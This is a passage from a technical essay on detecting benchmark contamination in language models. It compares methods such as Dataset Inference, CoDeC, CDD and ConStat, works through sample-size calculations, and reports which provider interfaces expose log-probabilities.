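The audit also includes a check against known training data. Qwen2.5's developers trained on the GSM8K training questions but removed material that overlapped heavily with the test questions. CoDeC gave 100% for the training questions and 27% for the test questions, which Zawalski and colleagues count as a success. But those scores are for the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. The base models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters scored 68%, 70% and 45% on the same training questions, all below the warning level. Zawalski and colleagues see low scores in large models as a sign that those models rely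 less on memorisation. That may be true, but it also means a low score doesn't rule out exposure.

### A test outside the original settings

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested Dataset Inference, its post-hoc variant and CoDeC on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models included Pythia, OLMo 2, medical models and Polish models. The methods gave the right verdict in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

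| Method | Correct verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Post-hoc variant | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |

By my count from their tables, the model had not trained on the data in 220 of the 335 cases, so always answering "not contaminated" would have been right 66% of the time. CoDeC's figure is low partly because scores between 60% and 80% count as inconclusive, and so never as correct.

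**Dataset Inference** worked well on the Pile, where it gave 28 correct verdicts out of 32. It did worse on real benchmarks, where the only available comparison set was usually another split of the same benchmark. OLMo 2 had trained on the GSM8K training split but not on MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. With each test split as the unseen set, the method flagged the training splits of all three benchmarks at every model size, including six false positives on MMLU and DROP. It also flagged preference data for five Polish base models that hadn't trained on it.

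The likely reason is that the two splits of a benchmark differ in difficulty, style or how their makers assembled them. With a thousand items or more, even a small difference produces a tiny p-value. Across all the experiments, the method also missed 25 of the 48 datasets that models had trained on.

Some of these misses may be due to the setup, since Zarzecki and colleagues used four item scores instead of 52 and didn't tune the method for each task. More scores wouldn't solve the problem of mismatched splits, and might make it worse by giving the regression more ways to pick up the mismatch.

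**The post-hoc variant** failed because benchmarks are too small to train a good text generator. With 2,000 texts per source, a text-only classifier separated real endings from generated ones with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, so the item scores could add little. The method missed every training dataset from the Pile and wrongly flagged the unseen Hacker News texts for all four Pythia models.

When Zarzecki and colleagues switched to endings from a generator trained on nearly all the text from each source, that AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. The method can work, but it needs far more text than a benchmark contains. The GSM8K test set, with 1,319 questions, was too small for the method to run.

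CoDeC couldn't distinguish a split the model had trained on from a matching test split it hadn't. For all four Pile sources and all four Pythia sizes, both the training and test splits scored above 80%. On European Parliament text, the test split scored slightly higher than the training split.

CoDeC's definition of contamination answers part of this criticism. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data, because training on similar data also raises the score. The test part of the Pile is as similar to the training part as possible, so by this definition both should score high. Familiarity with the style of the questions may also matter to someone who wants to know whether a model's benchmark score is inflated.

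The definition doesn't help a tester who wants to know whether the test questions themselves leaked, because legitimate training on the official training split can raise CoDeC's score for the test split. It also doesn't explain the results for OLMo 2 on GSM8K. All three models had trained on the training split, but it scored 86% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 56% for the 7-billion model and 17% for the 13-billion model, which is a miss under either definition. For the 7-billion model, the unseen test split scored above 80%.

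Zarzecki and colleagues nevertheless consider CoDeC useful for comparing many models on one benchmark. They applied it and Dataset Inference to Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, whose developers don't fully disclose the training data. Gemma 3 had consistently lower CoDeC scores and was the only family that Dataset Inference didn't flag on the GSM8K training split. They infer that Gemma 3 probably hadn't trained on that split. I put little weight on the CoDeC scores as evidence for this, because OLMo 2 scored as low as 17% after training on the same questions.

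### How many items a test needs

A negative result may mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test had too few items to detect the contamination. The expression αe√m from the start of this section gives a way to tell these apart. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the average score has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above its clean value. To reach that level 80% of the time, the expected shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.486 in total without intermediate rounding. Setting αe√m equal to 2.486 and solving for m gives the number of items that Shihab and colleagues recommend as a first estimate:

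$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha e}\right)^2.$$

If a tenth of the benchmark leaked and the score has an e of 0.5, the test needs about 2,500 items. The table gives other cases and the AUROC each e would imply for bell curves of equal width.

| e | AUROC for single items | All items leaked | Half leaked | A tenth leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 155 | 618 | 15,450 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 25 | 99 | 2,472 |
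| 1.0 | 0.76 | 6 | 25 | 618 |

Because α is squared, detecting a leak half as large takes four times as many items. Shihab and colleagues also prove that no test can avoid this trade-off. Each kind of access limits how far any method can separate seen items from clean ones. When that maximum separation times α√m is close to zero, no method detects contamination much more often than it raises false alarms.

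Most benchmarks have a fixed size, so in practice a tester would turn the formula around and ask how small a leak the test could detect. With the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and an e of 0.5, the answer is about 14% of the questions. This assumes that the tester knows the clean average exactly. If the tester has to estimate it from n₀ new items, m becomes

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1/m + 1/n_0}.$$

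With 250 new items, the effective sample size of the 1,319 questions is only about 210, and the smallest detectable leak rises to 34%. The test could then come back negative even if several hundred questions had leaked.

The separation e depends on how the items leaked. Shihab and colleagues further trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on web text that included 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, each appearing four times. They compared its loss with that of a model that had the same extra training without the questions.

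| What the training data contained | e due to exposure | Items needed to detect a 10% leak |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.0 | about 600 |
| Reworded question and answer | 0.7 | about 1,300 |
| The words in shuffled order | 0.4 | about 3,200 |
| Answer only | 0.0 | no number is enough |

The item counts follow from the formula above and apply only to this small model and this dose. The last row agrees with the earlier finding that whole-item scores can miss a model that trained only on the answers. Averaging more items can't help when each item's shift is zero.

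The formula proved unreliable where it recommended few items. Shihab and colleagues tried it on nine combinations of model and text in which seen and clean texts were random halves of the same collection. Tests with the recommended number of items should have detected contamination 80% of the time, but they did so between 1% and 74% of the time. The recommendation was typically only about 60% of the number needed. The separation e had barely changed between the planning data and the testing data. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the bell-curve approximation breaks down for small samples and that their significance test was somewhat too cautious, but they didn't separate the two causes.

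Their replacement simulates the planned test many times on items of known status and increases the number of items until the simulated detection rate reaches a target. In eight of the nine combinations, the resulting plans detected contamination 79% to 92% of the time. In the ninth, the simulated rate never reached the target, so the method produced no plan. The formula had given 22 items for that combination, and a test of that size detected contamination 1% of the time. The simulation requires items that the model is known to have seen and comparable items that it hasn't, and outsiders testing a closed model generally have neither.

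## Which models let an outsider read probabilities

Nearly all the detectors described so far need probabilities from the tested model, but they don't all need the same ones. An interface, the channel through which outside programs query a model, may return any of these:

- the log-probabilities of the tokens that the tester supplies
- the log-probabilities of the tokens that the model generates
- the most likely alternatives at each step, usually no more than 5 or 20.

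Perplexity and Min-K% measure how well the model predicts an item's exact wording, so they need the log-probabilities of supplied tokens. Log-probabilities of generated tokens can't replace these, because if the model continues half an item in its own words, the interface returns the log-probabilities of those words and not of the item's original wording.

Min-K%++ needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so a list of 20 alternatives isn't enough. Suppose the listed tokens hold 95% of the probability. The remaining 5% lowers the mean log-probability μ by 0.61 if 10,000 other tokens share it equally, but by only 0.38 if 100 do, and the tester can't tell which is the case. LOS-Net needs the actual token's rank and, in its main version, the top 1,000 probabilities.

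PaCoST is the main exception among the grey-box methods. It needs only the probability that the model replies "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. Log-probabilities of generated tokens are therefore enough, provided that "Yes" appears among the alternatives when the model replies "No".

| Detector | What it needs from the tested model | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, zlib, Min-K%, LogProber | Log-probabilities of supplied tokens | 1 run |
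| Reference model | The same, from both models | 1 run of each |
| CoDeC | Log-probabilities of supplied tokens | 6 runs |
| Order of four answer options | Log-probabilities of supplied tokens | 24 runs |
| 100 neighbours | Log-probabilities of supplied tokens | About 101 runs |
| Published order against n shuffled orders | Log-probabilities of supplied tokens | n + 1 runs |
| Min-K%++, Gap-K%, free-energy score | The whole vocabulary's probabilities at each position | 1 run |
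| LOS-Net | Supplied tokens' probabilities and ranks, plus the top 1,000 | 1 run |
| PaCoST | Probability of "Yes" as a generated token | 2 answers and 2 one-word replies |
| CDD | Text only | Dozens of answers |

### Open weights

A tester who has the weights can compute everything in the table with forward passes, each a single computation through the whole model. For a 200-token item and a vocabulary of 100,000, one pass produces 20 million probabilities, one for every candidate token at every position. This scores every token in the item except the first, which has no text before it. The tester can score that token too by putting a start-of-text marker in front.

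In late 2026 this includes some very strong models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, as well as the open Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models from earlier sections. The largest are hard to run. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up about 671 gigabytes, more than a single AI chip holds. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) queried DeepSeek and Kimi models through public interfaces and used only the text that came back.

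A tester who lacks the hardware to run an open model can rent access from a company that hosts it. The host decides whether its interface returns log-probabilities for text the tester supplies, even though the model's weights are public. The tester can check by sending a short passage and requesting its log-probabilities.

Contamination tests can become routine where an interface scores supplied text. NVIDIA's *codec* documents a version of CoDeC for NeMo Evaluator, the company's software for testing models. Release 26.03 has 27 ready-made tasks for benchmarks such as AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. GSM8K has separate tasks for its training and test questions. By default, a task runs up to 1,000 items, each once without context and five times with different contexts, for a maximum of about 6,000 runs. Some tasks, including those for AIME, GPQA and GSM8K, run only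 on a "completions" endpoint, which continues plain text, and not on a chat endpoint.

### What OpenAI returns

OpenAI's completions endpoint has an echo setting that returns the prompt along with the model's continuation. When testers also requested log-probabilities, they got a score for every token they supplied. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), OpenAI stopped allowing this combination in 2023, though developers could still use either setting alone. Users reported at the time that the combination still worked with two base models.

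OpenAI has probably shut down those models too. On 8 November 2026, OpenAI's *Create completion* still documented echo and up to five alternatives per token, but it named only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the base models babbage-002 and davinci-002. An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns.

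The best-documented reason for such restrictions is model theft. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes an attack that extracts some of a model's weights through its interface. The attack costs a tenth as much if the attacker can combine log-probabilities with logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the raw scores of chosen tokens. The researchers suggest prohibiting that combination and compare this to the 2023 change. Some developers speculated that OpenAI had other motives for the change, such as preventing outsiders from checking which texts a model trained on.

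OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, have mostly returned no log-probabilities. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, said this began with o1-preview. Some later models return them with reasoning switched off, but not always reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and received log-probabilities for the generated tokens. In one user's tests, requesting two or more alternative tokens caused server errors on three of the four models. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

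Whether a GPT-6 model returns log-probabilities depends on the version. As of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability options unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which implies they can return log-probabilities for generated text with reasoning off.

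### Google and Anthropic

Google introduced log-probabilities later and then withdrew them from newer models. An early user of Gemini 1.5 complained in *Get logprobs at output token level* of reaching a daily limit after three requests. On 16 July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature's official launch on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. The feature returned the log-probability of each generated token and of up to 20 alternatives.

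The Gemini 3 series no longer returns log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a forum thread online by August 2026, J_Kvt reported that neither Vertex AI nor Google AI Studio returned them for Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still provided them. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that they "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intentional, but gave no reason.

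Anthropic lets developers query Claude through software written for OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, as of 24 November 2026, states that this route ignores logit bias and requests for log-probabilities, and always leaves the log-probability field in the response empty.

A model is partly accessible if its interface returns log-probabilities for the tokens it generates but not for the text a tester supplies. PaCoST can run on such models. In November 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were apparently partly accessible with reasoning off, as Gemini 2.5 Flash was in August. Switching off reasoning doesn't change the weights, so whatever the model memorised is still there to detect, although its answers may be worse. GPT-4o has also returned log-probabilities for its output, but it is due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

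### Recovering the missing scores one token at a time

In principle, a tester can still work out an item's perplexity on a partly accessible model. The tester supplies the item up to a given position, requests one more token, and looks for the item's actual next token among the alternatives returned. Repeating this at every position takes 200 requests for a 200-token item, compared with one request on an interface that scores supplied text.

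Min-K% relies on the least likely tokens in a text, which are also the ones most likely to be missing from the list. In the phrase about lemons, "47" had a probability of 0.02 without exposure. As many as 49 other tokens could be equally likely, so "47" might not make the top 20. The tester would then know only that its probability was no higher than that of the last token listed.

Logit bias can close this gap. The tester raises the raw score of the missing token by an amount b, so that it appears in the list with a new probability q. The original probability p then follows from

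$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \ln \frac{q}{1-q} - b.$$

A bias of b = 10 raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.69, enough to put it in any list of top tokens. This works only if the interface accepts both settings together and reports probabilities after adding the bias. Banning the use of both together, as suggested to defend against model theft, would therefore also block this contamination check.

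### Chat formatting and the loss of prefill

Recovering scores this way also requires the model to continue the item as plain text. Chat interfaces make this difficult because they wrap every message in a template of special markers that show who is speaking. A chat model given half a benchmark question in the user's turn will usually reply to it rather than continue it.

Prefill solved much of this problem. The tester writes the beginning of the model's reply, and the model continues from where that text stops, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains. Lau and colleagues compared this with ordinary continuation and found that the model's top choice was the actual next token at 72.6% of positions with prefill and at 74.1% without any template.

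However, providers have begun to remove prefill. Claude 4.6 models reject it. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a user posted an error message from June 2026 stating that the model "does not support assistant message prefill". The removal also affects some black-box probes. Lau and colleagues count it among the main limits of theirs, which needs prefill but not probabilities.

With open weights, the tester can leave out the chat template, which is the right choice for items that may have appeared as web text in the pretraining data. If the developer instead fine-tuned the model on benchmark questions formatted as conversations, the tester should probably use the same template as in training.

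### Other obstacles

Reasoning changes what an answer's probability means. After a chain of reasoning that ends in "so the answer is C", almost any model will give C a probability near 1. The probability of answer y to question x over all possible chains r is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r).$$

An interface that showed only the final answer's log-probability would give the tester p(y | x, r), the probability of the answer given the question and a single reasoning chain. If the chain is hidden, the tester can't check whether the model worked the answer out or recalled it. With open weights, a tester can read the chain, or skip it and score the answer directly after the question.

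Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens, makes perplexities hard to compare between models. Suppose two models both give a sentence a total log-probability of −20, using natural logarithms. If one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 8, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters avoids this problem. Min-K% has no such simple fix, because it uses only the least likely tokens, and these differ when the models split the text differently.

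Hosts often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. This slightly changes the probabilities, so two hosts may return different scores for the same model and item. Large differences in perplexity should remain after rounding. A test such as CoDeC, which counts how many log-probabilities rose or fell, could be more sensitive to it if many of the changes are close to zero. It is safest to score the suspect and comparison items through the same host on the same day. Even then, a provider may change its system without notice. OpenAI's completions endpoint returned a "fingerprint" of the system's configuration to help developers notice such changes.

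### What the tests cost

Scoring text is much faster than generating it, because a model can process all the tokens of a supplied text in parallel but has to generate an answer one token at a time. For a 200-token item, perplexity takes one run on 200 tokens, while a detector that compares sampled answers, such as CDD, might need 50 answers of 300 tokens each, or 15,000 tokens. Computation per token is similar, so the sampled answers need about 75 times as much. A reasoning model may add thousands of hidden tokens to each answer.

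Some grey-box methods also take a lot of computation. Comparing a 200-token item with 100 neighbours means processing about 20,000 tokens, more than the 50 sampled answers in this example require, although the model can process the neighbours in parallel.

Text-only methods can also require less generation than sampling whole answers. Lau and colleagues request one token at each of 16 chosen positions per text, once with other texts from the same dataset placed before it and once without. This takes 32 requests per text, or at most 3,200 for a dataset of 100 texts. Checking every position of a 200-token text would take 400 requests. CoDeC, which also compares predictions with and without such context, covers nearly every position in six runs if the interface can score supplied text.

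## Probes that see only text, and what they lose

A text-only probe can run on any model that answers questions, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which return no log-probabilities. Without probabilities, the tester needs a task that a model will answer differently if it has memorised the item.

### Completing an item from its opening

The most direct probe gives the model the start of an item and compares the model's continuation with the original. In a GSM8K problem quoted in *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026), Martha loses half of her 18 crayons and then buys a new set of 20. Given only the first part, a model that has never seen the problem might just as well have her find three crayons, so a continuation in which she buys a new set of 20 suggests exposure. Luck could explain one such match, but not matches on dozens of items.

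Models often change a few words even when reproducing text they have memorized, so testers tend to measure the length of the longest common subsequence between the model's output and the original. This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

The tester can also name the dataset, for example by asking for the rest of a problem from the GSM8K test set. The name helps if the model learned it together with the item, and the tester can measure how much it helps by repeating the request without the name. But *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) points out that such probes depend on the name having leaked along with the items. The name would not help with a question that someone copied into a forum post without naming its source.

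A model's failure to complete an item is weak evidence that it has not trained on it, because developers try to stop models from reciting their training data. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the articles that the New York Times had submitted in its lawsuit against OpenAI as examples of near-verbatim copying. By May 2024 the models no longer reproduced the articles exactly, probably because of further training or output filters.

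### How OpenAI established exposure to SWE-bench Verified

A persistent tester can often get past such obstacles by rephrasing the request. OpenAI automated this in February 2026, using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, its tests and the original fix.
2. Over 15 turns, it varied its instructions, its questions and the prefilled start of the reply, adapting to what the model had written so far.
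3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information the reply contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. Researchers read the strong cases that OpenAI published.

In one case, GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and a hint that the code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Its fix contained the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password, although the hint didn't mention passwords. Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier and returned the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

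Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, along with the four lines of code beneath it. This is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks, because those lines were in the public Astropy code until the fix deleted them. A model could have learned them from an old copy of Astropy without seeing the task or its solution.

The second judge is an important safeguard, since GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them through its questions. Details as arbitrary as line numbers are very hard to guess, even in 15 attempts. The transcripts are therefore convincing for the tasks they cover, but they don't provide a false-positive rate or show what share of the 500 tasks each model had memorised.

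The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation because an estimated 30% of the tasks are broken.

### Guessing a masked option or word

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists TS-Guessing, which asks the model to restore a hidden part of a benchmark item, among the methods that need only ordinary access to a model. When the hidden part is a single word, the guess is either right or wrong, whereas a continuation can resemble the original to any degree.

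For multiple-choice questions, the hidden part can be a wrong option. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Perth, Hobart and a hidden fourth option. A model can't work out the fourth option just from knowing that the answer is Canberra. If it correctly fills in "Geelong", it has probably seen the question. Correctly filling in "Sydney" is weak evidence, because Sydney is an obvious wrong option that a model could guess.

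Ravichander and colleagues use BERT to pick the least predictable words to hide, and the tested model has to restore them one at a time. In their example, one hidden word is "radar", in a sentence about two people sitting still after someone taps on the front door. Min-K% also uses the least likely tokens, but here another model has to find them.

They flagged a passage if the model restored at least two such words. In a test on book excerpts, about half of them from books published after the models' training, 82% of the passages flagged for GPT-4 came from the older books. With completion from the first 50 words, the figure was only 57%, barely better than guessing. But the older books were well known, and the web probably contains many copies of their best-known passages. A benchmark question that appeared once in the training data would be much harder to detect.

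### Picking the original among altered copies

Recognising a text is easier than reciting it. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2025) give the model five options: the original item, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these". On one question from the XSum test set of news summaries, GPT-4 correctly picked the original. The model answers with a single letter, so filters that block copyrighted text don't interfere.

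Models tend to favour some positions in a list over others. To correct for this, Golchin and Surdeanu first run a quiz with four altered versions and no original, and note which positions the model picks less than a fifth of the time. They then put the original in each of those positions in turn and use the highest share of correct picks as the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate is

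$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is that highest share and p_e is how often the model picked the same position when the original was absent. If a model picks option B for 8 of 100 items without the original and for 60 with it, κ is 0.52/0.92, or about 0.57. The estimated contamination is then 57% to 60%.

This correction removes the preference for a position but not for natural wording. The first quiz contains only altered versions, so it can't measure whether a clean model would also pick the original because the synonyms sound slightly wrong. The neighbour method had the same problem with its altered copies.

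DE-COP, a similar quiz, shows the model a passage with three full paraphrases and asks which one comes from a named source. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, together with completion, guessing a masked name, and their own method, Familiarity Ranking. Familiarity Ranking gives the model a document's title and asks it to rank an original passage, a paraphrase and an unrelated passage by how likely they are to appear in the document. A fully correct ranking counts as a sign of membership in the training data.

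The experiment used six models released in 2023 and 2024, four of them closed. The table shows what share of passages from scientific papers each probe flagged. The older papers date from late 2020 and were probably in the training data, while the newer ones appeared after the models were trained.

| Probe | GPT-4o: older papers | GPT-4o: newer papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: older papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: newer papers |
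|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE-COP | 75% | 69% | 92% | 82% |
| Masked name | 61% | 50% | 64% | 60% |
| Familiarity Ranking | 46% | 32% | 47% | 34% |
| Completion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all six models and both sources of text, the AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.57. Claude picked the original for 82% of passages it couldn't have seen, so it must have been able to tell originals from paraphrases without relying on memory. This problem will probably get worse as models improve.

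The experiment may understate what the probes can do. Janicki and colleagues inferred membership from dates, so some of the supposed members may not have been in the training data. The second source was Wikipedia, where the newer texts were later versions of the same articles and probably shared much of their wording with the older ones. They also took passages from the more specialised parts of the papers, and such passages are unlikely to have many copies online. Many benchmarks have many copies, but none of the passages were benchmark items.

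### CDD: 50 answers to the same question

The probes so far test whether a model knows the wording of an item. CDD, by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, instead tests whether the model keeps giving nearly the same answer. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question once at temperature 0, always choosing the most likely token. This is the greedy answer.
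2. The model answers 50 more times at temperature 0.8, which lets less likely tokens through.
3. For each of the 50 answers, the tester counts the edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the greedy answer.
4. The tester computes the share of answers whose distance is at most 5% of the longest answer's length. Answers are cut off at 100 tokens, so the limit is five edits at most.
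5. If the share exceeds 1%, the tester flags the item.

With 50 answers, one near-copy of the greedy answer is enough, because 1/50 is 2%. Because CDD compares answers with the greedy answer instead of the benchmark's own solution, it can also catch a model that trained on a different solution to the same problem.

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on HumanEval or GSM8K with different amounts of leaked data, then tested CDD on 2,224 cases built from those models. CDD was right about 71% of the time on both benchmarks.

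The argument for CDD is that if a model gives its tokens an average probability of 0.95, the chance of sampling the same 100 tokens again is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so repeated answers point to memorisation. This depends heavily on the 0.95. At 0.99 the chance is 37%, and a strong model may well be that certain of a routine solution it worked out for itself. Repetition is even weaker evidence when answers are short, since any model that knows a one-word answer will keep repeating it. This would explain CDD's false alarms with Qwen2.5 on MMLU.

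CDD also misses models that have learned from an item but still give varied answers to it. Sela fine-tuned Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters on three benchmarks for three epochs. When the data contained one copy of each leaked item, CDD's accuracy with the largest model was between 50% and 53% in all nine combinations of benchmark and training method, even at the threshold that suited CDD best. Token probabilities revealed the exposure in most of those combinations.

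With ten copies of each GSM8K problem, CDD reached 96% when training changed all the weights, but stayed at 51% with a small LoRA adapter. The model trained with the adapter had learned the format of the solutions but wrote a different solution each time. On MATH, where solutions are about twice as long, CDD stayed at 51% even when training changed all the weights.

### ConStat: scores on comparable tests

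ConStat doesn't look for memorised items at all. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev define contamination as a score that is higher than the model's results on comparable tests would predict. Their method needs only benchmark scores:

1. Choose a reference benchmark that tests the same ability, and a set of reference models.
2. Score the reference models on both benchmarks.
3. Fit a curve that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the original one.
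4. Compare the tested model's actual score with its expected score.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled models and items to estimate how uncertain the difference is.

The curve matches scores by rank. If F_ref(s) is the share of reference models that score at most s on the reference benchmark, and F_orig is the same for the original benchmark, then

$$\text{expected score} = F_{\text{orig}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big).$$

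A model that beats 80% of other models on one benchmark should beat about 80% of them on the other. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The original benchmark is harder, so the model's expected score there is 37%. It scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

The choice of reference benchmark determines what the result means. If a model does worse on reworded versions of the same questions, it has probably memorised the original wording. If it does worse only on new questions of the same kind, what it learned carries over to rewordings but no further. A gap between two benchmarks is harder to interpret. Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its result on another maths benchmark, but the other benchmark was multiple-choice and required an immediate answer. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this format put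 a small model trained for step-by-step reasoning at a disadvantage.

In controlled tests, they fine-tuned models on benchmark questions or on reworded versions of them. They identified 89% of the models trained on the exact questions by comparison with reworded questions, and 98% of all the contaminated models by comparison with new questions. The estimated inflation also closely followed the true inflation, which they measured on the half of each benchmark kept out of training. Among well-known models, the method estimated inflation of about 8 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and 7 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC.

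ConStat estimates how many points a model gained from contamination, which most detectors can't do. But it can't show that any item was in the training data, and by design it doesn't count exposure that didn't raise the score. It also measures inflation only relative to the reference models, so if they all gained five points from exposure, a model that gained the same five would appear uncontaminated.

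### Why sampled text can't beat the full distribution

A model writes by sampling tokens from its probabilities, so a sampled answer contains no information about the training data beyond what is in those probabilities. Suppose a test on 50 sampled answers catches 40% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A tester with the full distribution could draw 50 answers from it, run the same test and get the same rates. The best test on the full distribution is therefore at least as good as the best test on the text. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality.

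The argument assumes that both probes use the same prompts and that the probe with access to probabilities sees the full distribution, meaning the probability of every token after every possible beginning of an answer. An item's perplexity is one number computed from that distribution, so a text-only probe can still beat it. For example, if a model was trained only on the answers, its sampled answers may reveal more than its perplexity on the questions.

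### The best membership test and the loss

The likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful test for deciding between two fully specified hypotheses, which here are that the item was in the training data and that it wasn't. According to *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021), under certain assumptions this test is roughly equivalent to comparing the model's loss on the item with a fixed threshold.

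Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, had already derived a version with a separate threshold for each item. They assume that each candidate item was in the training data with the same probability λ, independently of the others. They also assume that training is random and produces the weights θ with probability

$$P(\theta \mid \text{training data}) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} \ell(\theta, z_i)\Big),$$

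where ℓ(θ, z_i) is the loss on training item z_i and T is a "temperature" that sets how random the training is. Weights with a low total loss are more probable, and nothing else about them matters.

Adding an item z to the training data multiplies this expression by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) and changes the normalising constant. Everything that involves the other items cancels when the tester compares the two cases. If the other training items are known, the log-odds that z was a member are

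$$\ln\frac{P(\text{member})}{P(\text{non-member})} = \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T}.$$

Here τ(z) is a kind of average of the loss on z over models trained without z. If the tester doesn't know the other items, they average the resulting probability of membership over the possibilities. Either way, the tested model's weights affect this probability only through the model's loss on z.

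The sentence about 47 lemons has a loss of 1.1, where 1.6 would be typical without exposure. If T is 0.5, the last term is 1, which multiplies the odds of membership by e, or about 2.7. If half of all candidates are members, the probability that this one is a member rises from 50% to 73%. If only a tenth are, it rises from 10% to 23%. For the apples question, where both losses are 1.1, the probability doesn't change.

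Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that black-box access is as good as white-box access, but by "black-box" they mean that the tester can read the loss. In the terms used here, their theorem shows that white-box access adds nothing to grey-box access, but it does not show that text is enough. The tester must still estimate τ(z), the correction for difficulty that reference models and neighbours are meant to provide. Treating τ(z) as the same for every item gives the simple low-loss rule.

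The assumption about training is questionable, as Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*. Models usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps of a fixed, often large size based on small batches of data. The probability of ending up with particular weights therefore also depends on the slope and curvature of the loss around them. In their analysis, the best test needs the weights. An attack based on this test beat earlier attacks in simple settings.

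The analysis by Suri and colleagues also relies on assumptions, such as a loss shaped like a parabola near its minimum and training that has settled into a steady state. A large language model that sees most of its data only once or twice may not satisfy these either. If they are right, grey-box detectors fall short of what white-box ones could achieve. Their result doesn't help text-only probes, because the argument about sampling doesn't depend on either theorem.

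### What sampling costs

A tester without probabilities can estimate them by asking for the next word many times and counting. If a token has probability p, the number of samples needed for a standard error of a fraction r of p is

$$n = \frac{1-p}{r^2\,p}.$$

| Probability of the token | Samples for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 233 |
| 0.02 | 4,900 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 |

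Grey-box access gives the exact probability of every token in a single reading of the text. Estimating these probabilities by sampling requires the most samples for unlikely tokens, which are the ones that Min-K% uses.

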